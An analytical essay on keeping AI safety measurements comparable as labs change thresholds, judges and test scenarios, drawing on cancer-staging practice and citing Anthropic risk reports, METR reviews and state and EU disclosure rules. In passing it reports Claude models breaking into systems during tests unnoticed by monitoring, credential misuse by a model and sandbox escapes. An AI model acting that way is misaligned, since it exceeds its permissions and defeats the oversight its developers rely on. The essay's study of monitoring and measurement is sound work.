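Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress may continue without it. That purpose is coherent, but readers can now learn little from the threshold about how much of the research AI is doing, unless AI can do all of it or progress visibly speeds up.

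This revision took effect on July 8, and the August Risk Report assesses Anthropic's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic concluded that neither could replace its researchers. It based this partly on a test, reported by thezvi, in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had once solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers that model's score and probably exaggerates Model 2's lead over it.

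METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In its review of the previous report, METR (2026) had found Anthropic's case for calling the research risk "very low" inadequate.

The public can't easily decide who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The verdict matters because once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions.

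### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" without redefining either level. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including the break-ins by Claude models during tests. These incidents had made Anthropic less certain which level its models belonged in.

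The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The incidents were still a reason for doubt, because they involved both bad behaviour and a failure to detect it. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would catch serious misconduct, but it found the break-ins only when it searched old transcripts.

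The earlier ratings show how little readers can learn from the label alone. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first in the series, and Anthropic followed it with reports on individual models.

| Date | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
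| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Unchanged from Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the same label. In August it changed the label, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported the old one. A chart of the labels alone would show no change in April and a jump in August, whereas the text of the reports suggests that the risk rose in April and that Anthropic became less confident in August.

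Mowshowitz thinks the August report's overall rating of "very low" was never justified, because the report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. The argument holds if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, but Anthropic's ratings have no strict definition, as Mowshowitz also notes. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the overall risk medium.

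METR examined the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

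METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked it. METR's finding makes the next rating hard to predict from this one. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model could be riskier even if Anthropic aligned it just as well.

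Anthropic also corrected an old rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Because of a wrong "internal use" flag, about 50,000 people who worked for outside contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Claude without those classifiers. Anthropic therefore changed February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". August's rating is also "low", so without the correction the risk would have seemed to rise between February and August.

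The misalignment rating may need the same treatment, because Anthropic didn't yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 when it rated the risk "very low" in February.

### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have added and removed whole categories. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall, only because its written arguments narrowly crossed the medium threshold for persuasion. Version 2, from April 2025, removed the medium level and stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. The framework no longer had a rating for GPT-4o's persuasiveness, even though the model tested in 2024 had not become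 any less persuasive.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. An unchanged Google model could therefore have crossed a manipulation threshold in October that did not exist in August.

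Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion. Mowshowitz thinks it should have one, and points out that a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual refusals was better than Mythos at running an influence campaign. The policy doesn't cover hacking ability either, although that was the main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Listing the thresholds each company's models have crossed is therefore a poor way to compare companies or track one over several years.

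### When a revision is worth the break

Some thresholds are worth replacing. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company set that threshold while it was still working out which risks to worry about. A year later, it decided that the ability, at the level it had described, did not justify those safeguards, and it kept the threshold only as a trigger for more testing. Keeping the original requirement would have made the record easier to follow but directed effort at the wrong models. When Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 of the policy, it also said that the levels it had set in advance had proved much more ambiguous than it expected.

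Fixed wording would not guarantee an honest record either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of the company's justifications for the rewrite was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Crossing one could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 reduced that pressure by separating what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which partly meant promising less.

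Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants the bar for changing them to be much higher, especially when they are about to be applied to a model. Companies in a hurry to release a model can usually find a reason why a threshold shouldn't count. Mowshowitz expects them to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. If that is right, the levels matter less to safety than they seem to, but they are an even worse guide to trends, because a model's level partly reflects what the company had already decided about it.

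Anthropic keeps its old policies online, with a changelog and marked-up copies for most of the smaller revisions, so readers can see how the wording changed. But it usually doesn't report whether a new model would have reached the thresholds as previously worded. The two latest threshold revisions, in May and July, each made a threshold harder to reach, so Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold is less reassuring than the same finding would have been in April.

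## How labs can keep a safety trend comparable

The manual that American doctors use to stage cancer went through eight editions between 1977 and 2018, and the tests used to determine a cancer's stage improved throughout. Oncologists have had decades to work out how to compare figures across such changes. Their safeguards leave a record that lets later researchers detect stage migration and sometimes undo it, though they don't prevent it. AI developers could adopt versions of these safeguards. They can also run the old and new tools on the same cases before switching, which cancer researchers can seldom do.

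### Naming the edition

Doctors use the manual, published by the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC), to classify a tumour by its size or extent (T), its spread to nearby lymph nodes (N) and its spread to distant organs (M), and then combine these categories into a stage. Gress, Edge and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of Cancer Staging*, the opening chapter of the eighth edition, acknowledge that revisions can make it difficult to compare patients' outcomes over time. They write that the AJCC therefore makes changes "with deliberate care", historically every five to seven years. Each edition applies to patients diagnosed from a set date, so doctors use the seventh edition to stage a patient diagnosed in December 2017 and the eighth for one diagnosed a month later.

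Set dates are not enough, because organisations don't all switch at once. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), which develops the system with the AJCC, brought in the eighth edition a year before the AJCC did. UICC (2025) therefore recommends always stating the edition when reporting data. The two bodies also apply the same edition slightly differently. Under the AJCC's rules, a doctor rounds a 20.4 mm tumour down to 20 mm and groups it with tumours of up to 20 mm. The UICC doesn't round, so the same tumour would go into the next group up.

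Cancer registries record the staging edition for each patient. KCR's *AJCC Staging Edition*, a page of the Kentucky registry's manual, lists it as a required field, with a code for each edition and another for unknown editions. Registries can also automate this. NAACCR's *Standards for Cancer Registries, Volume II* (2003), a data dictionary for North American registries, describes staging software that returns its version number with its results.

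For an AI developer, the equivalent is a version stamp on every score that identifies the judge model, its instructions and settings, the investigator, the scenario set, the cut-off, and the wording of any category or threshold. The stamp needs the instructions as well as the judge's name because both affect the scores. Zhang and Yang found that rewording the instructions partly fixed a judge that had been giving nearly every proposal the same score. They also warn that a dated version of a commercial model is not guaranteed to stay unchanged, so a developer that uses one should record when it ran the judge.

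The software that runs the test should automatically record the settings with the result. Gray Swan found runs labelled "without thinking" in which the models had reasoned first, and an automatic record could prevent this kind of mistake.

The AJCC also keeps an older scale in use. Its eighth edition takes account of biological markers in some cancers, but doctors can still assign a separate stage from anatomy alone, so researchers can compare patients who had the marker tests with patients who did not. A developer that rewords a risk threshold could likewise judge its next few models under both wordings. When Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold in May, it could have kept the record continuous by stating whether each new model would have reached the old threshold.

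### Keeping the raw findings

A version stamp shows that two figures are not comparable, but researchers need the findings behind the figures to make them comparable. Registrars working with SEER, the US government's cancer registry programme, record three main items, which describe the primary tumour, the regional lymph nodes and any distant spread. SEER then derives T, N, M and the stage from those items. If the staging rules change, researchers can restage earlier patients, provided the original items are detailed enough. They could not do this if the registry had stored only "stage II".

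Gress and colleagues set out two further rules that are useful here. First, doctors must not revise the stage they assigned before treatment to reflect what a surgeon later finds. They record the stage after surgery separately, so both remain available. Second, missing information must not count as a good result. A doctor who is unsure between two categories chooses the lower one, but a registrar who lacks the information must record the stage as unknown.

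AI developers can store the full transcript of each test session, including tool results, along with the judge's score on each dimension. A new judge can then re-score the old transcripts, as pathologists re-read the biopsy slides in Albertsen's study, and the developer can publish the new scores next to the originals. Sessions that crashed or could not be scored should count as missing. If 640 of 3,200 sessions crash and the judge flags 64 of the rest, the misbehaviour rate is 2.5%. Counting the crashed sessions as clean would lower it to 2.0%.

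To test an old model on new scenarios, the developer also needs a snapshot it can still run, along with the software that connected the model to its tools.

### Marking what only a sensitive test can find

Pathologists normally examine lymph nodes under a microscope with a routine stain, but antibody stains and molecular tests can reveal single tumour cells that it misses. *Breast Cancer Staging* links some of the changes in the manual's sixth edition to the growing use of these tests. If every such cell counted as spread, hospitals with the most sensitive laboratories would move many patients to a later stage.

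The AJCC limits this with a mark for nodes that contain only isolated tumour cells, in clusters no larger than 0.2 mm. Such a node usually still counts as negative, but the doctor writes N0(i+) instead of N0. A similar mark, N0(mol+), covers traces that only a molecular test found. In AJCC's training example *Breast Case # 2* (2018), a patient has a 4.1 cm breast tumour and one node in which only the antibody stain revealed tumour cells. The correct answer classes the nodes as negative and uses the mark to keep the finding on record. ICCR's *Lymph nodes contain only isolated tumour cells*, an international reporting standard, also includes a count of such nodes when pathologists find no larger deposits.

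Registrars record whether anyone used the sensitive test at all. LSUHSC's *Coding Regional Lymph Nodes for Breast*, a guide written for the sixth edition, gives these codes for nodes that look clean under the routine stain:

| Antibody stain | Code |
|---|---|
| Not done, or unknown whether done | 000 |
| Done, no tumour cells found | 001 |
| Done, isolated tumour cells found | 002 |
| Done, positive, but size not stated | 009 |

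Without separate codes for the first two rows, a hospital that never used the antibody stain would look the same as one that used it and found nothing.

This safeguard is only partial because the rule depends on the deposit's size. A deposit of 1 mm counts as spread even if only the antibody stain revealed it, so better stains can still move patients to a later stage. The AJCC also makes exceptions for melanoma and Merkel cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, in which even isolated tumour cells make a node positive.

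When a developer adds a new kind of tool, such as a white-box method, it could report that tool's findings separately. Suppose a judge flags 2.0% of a new model's transcripts as dishonest, and readouts of the model's activations reveal dishonesty in another 1.2% that the judge passed. The developer would publish both figures but compare only the 2.0% with last year's rate. For older models, it would write "readouts not used" instead of leaving a blank that readers might take for zero.

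The reason for separating the findings is different in AI. The AJCC leaves isolated cells out of the stage partly because their effect on survival is uncertain. But a lie that only a readout can reveal may be more dangerous than one a judge can see, so a developer deciding whether to release the model should count both. It could add the readout findings to the main rate once it has applied the method to the older models too. It could also decide in advance, as the AJCC did for melanoma, that some findings, such as an escape from a sandbox, always count in full.

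### Totals that don't depend on categories

Reporting outcomes for all patients together is more a habit of careful researchers than a staging rule. In the Medicare study of PET scans, survival rose in stage IV but stayed flat among all patients, which exposed the stage migration. The total has to include patients whose stage is unknown, because leaving them out would make it depend on the staging. Gress and colleagues also want doctors to record every patient's pre-treatment stage. Not everyone has surgery, so this may be the only stage researchers can use to compare all patients.

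The equivalent in a system card is a rate over all test sessions, regardless of the category or severity the developer assigned to each. When OpenAI split its missing-image test into strict and lenient prompts, it could have also published the combined rate to continue the series it began in August. A regulator or developer that sorts models into risk levels can publish the number of models in each level and the average across all models.

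A total can still change because the mix of scenarios has changed, which labs can prevent by giving each kind of scenario a fixed weight. In the earlier audit example, the new model misbehaved less often than the old one in both misuse attempts (8% against 10%) and routine tasks (0.8% against 1%), and looked worse only because its audit contained more misuse attempts. If misuse attempts make up half of the total for both models, the rates are 5.5% for the old model and 4.4% for the new one. If they make up 80% for both, the rates are 8.2% and 6.56%. The new model's rate is a fifth lower with either weighting.

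If the new tool finds more misbehaviour in every category because it is more sensitive, neither totals nor fixed weights correct for the difference. The developer has to measure how much more the new tool finds than the old one.

### An overlap run, step by step

An overlap run, in which both tools measure the same models, has six steps:

1. Before retiring the old tool, choose at least one model to test with both tools, and preferably several that behave differently.
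2. Run both tools with the same model settings. If only the judge is changing, have both judges score the same transcripts.
3. Divide the new tool's reading by the old tool's reading. The result is the link factor.
4. Multiply the older readings by the link factor to put them on the new tool's scale.
5. Check the factor on another model by running both tools on it too.
6. Publish the original readings, the converted ones, and the link factor with its margin of error.

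Suppose a developer measures misbehaviour in models A and B with tool 1, then switches to the more sensitive tool 2 to measure B and C.

| Model | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | – | 3.6% |
| B | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| C | – | 2.25% | 2.25% |

If the developer published only each model's figure from its release, the series would be 2.0%, 1.5% and 2.25%, and C would look 50% worse than B. But tool 2 measures B at 2.7% where tool 1 measured 1.5%, so the link factor is 2.7 / 1.5 = 1.8. Multiplying A's 2.0% by 1.8 gives a linked series of 3.6%, 2.7% and 2.25%, in which misbehaviour falls by 25% from A to B and by about 17% from B to C. The comparison between B and C doesn't use the link factor, because tool 2 measured both models.

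The converted figure for A assumes that if tool 2 catches 1.8 times as many of B's cases as tool 1 does, it also catches 1.8 times as many of A's. That would be true, for example, if tool 1 caught half of each model's cases, tool 2 caught 90%, and neither raised false alarms.

The developer can test the assumption by running tool 2 on A. A reading near 3.6% would support it. If the reading were 2.8%, tool 2 would show almost no improvement from A to B, while tool 1 showed a fall of a quarter. People would then have to read the transcripts on which the tools disagreed to find out which was wrong. A match would not prove that both tools are fair, because both could be missing the same share of B's cases. After the test, the developer no longer needs the converted figure for A, but the result shows how far to trust the conversion factor for even older models that nobody can run any more.

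Link factors can vary widely between models. When Anthropic tested four models with an old and a new automated attacker in September, the new attacker's success rate was about 6 times the old one's for Fable 5.1, 9 times for Fable 5, 34 times for Opus 5 and 65 times for Sonnet 5. An older fallback model answered many of the requests sent to the two Fable models, but even between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 the factor nearly doubled. No single factor could have converted the old results, so the only safe method was to re-test every model.

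False alarms also upset the link. If tool 2 wrongly flagged 1% of good responses, it would read B at 3.67%, and the link factor would be 2.45. The converted figure for A would then be 4.9%, although tool 2 would actually read A at 4.56%. With two models in the overlap run, the developer can fit a straight line instead:

new reading = 1.0% + 1.78 × old reading

This gives the right answer for both models, but a line can always fit two points, so testing it requires a third model.

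Small samples make the link factor imprecise. In 3,200 sessions, readings of 1.5% and 2.7% amount to 48 and 86 flagged sessions. If each tool is run on separate sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the link factor runs from about 1.3 to 2.6. If two judges score the same transcripts, and the new judge flags everything the old one did, the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 2.2. Errors also compound along a chain, so three links that are each 10% too high make the oldest figure 33% too high.

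### A precedent from capability measurement

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an overlap run of this kind. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the model would complete half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It then re-estimated older models and published the old and new values together, including these:

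| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, so some of this variation is noise. Even so, METR was right not to rely on a single link factor. Applying the factor for Opus 4.5 to GPT-4 would have given 9.4 minutes, more than two and a half times the value METR measured.

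The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Both figures cover much the same models and period, but someone who had seen only the old one in 2025 and the new one in 2026 might have concluded that AI progress had sped up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the better suite worth a slight change in what it measures.

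Because METR had changed the tasks and the software together, it ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but overall the software explained only a small share of the changes. A safety team that replaces its scenarios and its judge at the same time needs a similar test to tell which change moved the figures.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, some had been far from the frontier when they were released, and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For the three oldest models in the trend, METR used the old estimates. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the two suites agree, because both trends use the same estimates for those three models. METR had run two other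 models on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them. This is easier for a developer, which controls when its own models retire. It can run the new tool on an old model before retiring it, and keep a working copy for later.

A fair objection to this re-testing is that it takes a lot of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because people check the runs for cheating. Re-testing four older models alongside a new one could take five times as many runs. However, Anthropic already runs each new audit on several predecessors, so it has already done most of the work and would only need to publish the averages as numbers.

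Labs can also keep a record of revisions, as METR does. Its page provides both versions of the estimates and a dated list of changes, including a March 2026 correction of a mistake that had affected the measurements.

### Checking a new judge on anchors

A judge can be checked much more cheaply than a whole audit. Zhang and Yang, who found that judge updates can shift the scale, reorder the outputs or destroy the differences between them, propose a check that takes about 200 judge calls. Both judges score an anchor set before the new one scores anything that matters. The set in their study had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The developer then works through three questions in order:

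| Question | Warning sign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped separating good from bad? | More than half of its scores are identical, or its average scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations (SD) | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less well than two runs of either judge alone | Re-score the old outputs with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
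| Has only the strictness changed? | More than 10% of the anchors end up on a different side of the cut-off | Correct the scores using the anchors |

For a safety audit, the anchors would be stored transcripts, some with blatant misbehaviour, some with clearly good conduct and some in between. People would need to agree on the labels first.

The check is promising but has had little testing. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing data from the three open-weight updates, so its success on those is weak evidence. They then applied it unchanged to two commercial updates, and both times the result was that the scores needed correcting. For GPT-5.5, a larger test supported that result but also showed how much a small anchor set can miss. Only 12.5% of the anchors had switched sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the wider pool.

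The order question may also be a stricter test than it looks. In the wider pool, all three open-weight updates changed the ranking by more than chance, including the Qwen update, which mainly changed strictness. A developer that followed the table literally might have to re-score its old outputs after almost every update. This is feasible if it has kept the transcripts, and it is safer than applying a correction.

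Zhang and Yang advise using at least 24 anchors and running a larger check when a result falls close to a threshold. For example, when they resampled the anchors for their flawed Mistral judge, the difference between sound and flawed work fell below 0.30 SD only about half the time. The 93% share of identical scores was a much clearer warning.

Anchors must also cover the full range of scores. The old Gemma judge scored every anchor between 6 and 8 points, which was too narrow to show how its scale related to the new judge's. A correction fitted to 24 of those anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD. An AI developer would have the same problem if it took anchors only from badly behaved old models.

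Several laboratories can also share a reference. Tempest-Walters (2026) notes in *Toward AI epidemiology* that early cholesterol tests had too much error and bias for valid comparisons between populations, until an American government programme established a common reference method across more than 500 laboratories. AI developers could start by having their judges score one shared set of transcripts, which would show whose judge was stricter without anyone running a rival's model.

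### Linking tests statistically

Exam boards face a similar problem when this year's candidates sit different questions from last year's. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question on one scale. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies the simplest version, the Rasch model, to language models. With ability θ and difficulty β, it can be written as:

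probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

For a safety test, a "correct answer" could mean resisting an attack. Suppose model A resists 80% of the attacks in an old test, and model C resists 80% in a new one. Model B took both tests and resisted 88% of the old attacks and 73% of the new ones. Under the Rasch model, with equally difficult attacks within each test, the new attacks are about 1.0 harder on the scale. C would therefore resist about 92% of the old attacks, which makes it clearly more robust than A despite their equal scores.

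AI models are easier to compare across tests than people are, because a developer can give every question to every model it still has. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that human candidates can rarely answer every question, so exam boards have to link their tests through smaller, less reliable anchor sets of shared questions.

Retired models need another approach. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) use fixed parameter calibration, a standard method in human testing. They first estimate the difficulty of the questions in the original tests from the answers of many reference models, and choose a varied set of anchor questions. When they add a new test, they estimate the difficulty of its questions but hold the anchors' values fixed. Re-estimating everything each time would shift the whole scale, so fixing the anchors keeps earlier models' scores comparable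 without running those models again.

They tried this on two collections of knowledge and reasoning tests, with about 400 models each. Using 100 anchor questions per test, they predicted a model's full score to within two to three percentage points on average. Anchors spread across the full range of difficulty worked much better than the questions that individually best separated strong models from weak ones.

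This method is too imprecise for many safety rates. An error of two points would hide the difference between deception rates of 2.1% and 1.6%. The method suits tests that models often fail, such as repeated attacks by a strong attacker. It also needs many reference models. On one of the two collections, its results were unstable with 25 and became reliable only with roughly 100. No developer has that many generations of its own, but a developer could add open-weight models from elsewhere. For small differences in rare behaviour, running both models on the same large test is still better.

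### What fixed tests miss

Anchors and overlap runs both depend on keeping some material unchanged, but unchanged tests become less useful over time because the best models may come to pass nearly everything. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much a question can still show about future models by measuring how steeply the chance of success rises with ability at the best current model's level. Under the Rasch model, this slope is 0.25 for a question that the best model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 99%, it is 0.01, so the question barely distinguishes between strong models. METR's task suite has already reached this point, and METR warns on the suite's page that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

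Developers can replace questions that no longer distinguish between models and still keep scores on the same scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed anchor set for models within that set's range. For models outside it, the paper generates new questions near the limit of what they can do and links them to the same scale. For a safety trend, the developer should add harder scenarios while the old ones still produce some failures, because once no model fails the old scenarios, their results can't be used to link the new ones to the scale.

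Faulty scenarios limit how low a measured misbehaviour rate can fall. METR (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that saturates at 98% because the remaining tasks are broken or mislabelled. Similarly, if the judge in a safety audit records misbehaviour in 2% of scenarios whatever the model does, no model can score below 2%, and the audit cannot show any further improvement. People should therefore read the failures that persist across model generations before reusing those scenarios.

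A fixed test can also leak into training data, or developers can train on cases similar to those in the test, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail dilemmas. Keeping the scenarios private helps prevent leaks. When METR runs open models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that agree to retain no data. To detect either problem, a developer can write fresh scenarios of the same kind and run old and new models on both sets. If the new model improves on the fixed set but not on the fresh one, the fixed set has probably stopped measuring the wider behaviour, and the developer should end that series rather than extend it.

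A fixed test can't detect behaviour nobody thought of when writing it, and this is its most serious limitation. Anthropic's classifier flagged misuse of credentials by Mythos 5.1 in the full training mix, but none in the fixed set of environments. A developer that kept only the fixed set would have had a comparable trend but missed the misuse.

An audit needs a fixed part to track the trend and a changing part to find new kinds of misbehaviour, with separate results for each. When the changing part reveals a new kind, the developer can immediately test older models for it, as Anthropic did with sandbox escapes, so that the new measure covers earlier generations from the start.

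The fixed core has to be large because serious misbehaviour is rare. A developer needs about 11,000 sessions per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, more than twice as many as Anthropic ran in September. With 1,000 sessions, the rate would have to fall from 2.0% to about 0.6% for the same chance of detection. A developer that can't run a larger core could combine related measures or compare models several generations apart, and treat small changes between neighbouring releases as inconclusive.

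## What regulators would need to ask for

Developers could adopt all of these safeguards voluntarily, but an overlap run costs money, and a developer whose new model looks better under mismatched tools has little reason to pay for one. Three American states and the European Union already have rules on what large developers must disclose about safety. These rules require a good deal of information about each new model, but very little that would let a reader compare it with the previous one.

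### What the existing rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company therefore doesn't have to publish a deception rate unless its assessment of that risk relies on one.

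New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same summaries. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries in a machine-readable format and, from 2028, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audit goes beyond what California and New York require. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but its task is to check the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law, which doesn't require comparable figures. A developer could pass the audit even if it changed its judge at every release and never re-tested an old model.

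All three states require a developer to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. A reworded risk threshold, such as Anthropic's in May, would normally qualify. A new judge or set of scenarios might not, because frameworks are seldom that detailed. The states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that knowingly presented the effect of a new judge as a fall in catastrophic risk could break this rule, but outsiders would have to know that the judge had changed to detect the violation.

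The EU asks for more. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report with all the relevant test results, a description of how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

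An account of the scoring should identify the judge, but the Code doesn't expressly call for the judge's version or instructions. The Code calls for a comparison of scores across "model versions", but the glossary uses that term for variants of one model, such as versions with different tools or safeguards, so the comparison doesn't have to include a model from an earlier generation.

Several provisions of the Code deal with changes in detection. A signatory may have to update its report on a model already on the market when evaluation methods improve, and every update needs a dated changelog. It may also need to tell the AI Office if a model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read, as may have happened with GPT-5.2. Signatories must also describe the limits of their safeguards. The Code gives the example of training on bad behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify.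 But the public may see little of this, because signatories publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Public summary | Public summary | Public, machine-readable summary | Full results to the AI Office |
| Version of the tool | No | No | No | Not expressly |
| Results for earlier models | No | No | No | Only to claim that a new model is similarly safe |
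| Notice of changed methods | Only if the framework changes materially | Only if the framework changes materially | Only if the framework changes materially | Changelogs for the framework and model reports |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |

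### When a new model counts as no riskier than an old one

Under the Code, a signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, where a higher score means more dangerous ability, must be no higher than the reference model's. There must also be no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need an outside evaluation for that risk, and one that qualifies for every risk doesn't need six-monthly updates to its report.

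*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can use this provision for Sonnet. The comparison is reasonable because the company can test both models in the same week with the same tools.

Comparing a new model with an older one is riskier. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, but it doesn't say that both scores must come from the same version of a test, or that testers must try equally hard to bring out each model's abilities. Suppose the reference model scored 60% last year, and the new model would have scored 66% on the same test but scores 58% on this year's harder version. The new model could qualify despite being more capable. If testers have instead become better at drawing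 out a model's abilities, a new model no more capable than the old one could score 66% and fail to qualify.

Small increases in capability can also add up. Signatories may disregard a minor rise, and the conditions don't clearly prevent a model that qualified from becoming the reference for the next one, once it has completed the full risk assessment. If five successive releases each gained two points, the last would be ten points above the original. The Code's requirement for a wide safety margin makes this less likely, but always comparing new models with the original would prevent it.

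A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such grounds may be missing only because the tests of the time were weaker. Samwald and colleagues address late discoveries by giving the signatory six months, after a reference model loses its status, to find another one or do the work it skipped on the newer model.

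### Why a count of incidents is a weak trend

Incident reports might seem to avoid these problems, because they concern real events and not tests. But the number of reports depends on much more than how dangerous the models are:

reports = sessions × incidents per session × share detected × share that must be reported

Suppose that from one year to the next, use of a model doubles, the developer improves its monitoring, and legislators widen the definition of a reportable incident.

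| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected | 30% | 60% |
| Share of detected incidents that must be reported | 50% | 75% |
| Reports | 30 | 90 |

Reports triple, although the number of incidents is the same and each session is half as risky. A developer could also halve its reports by detecting half as many incidents.

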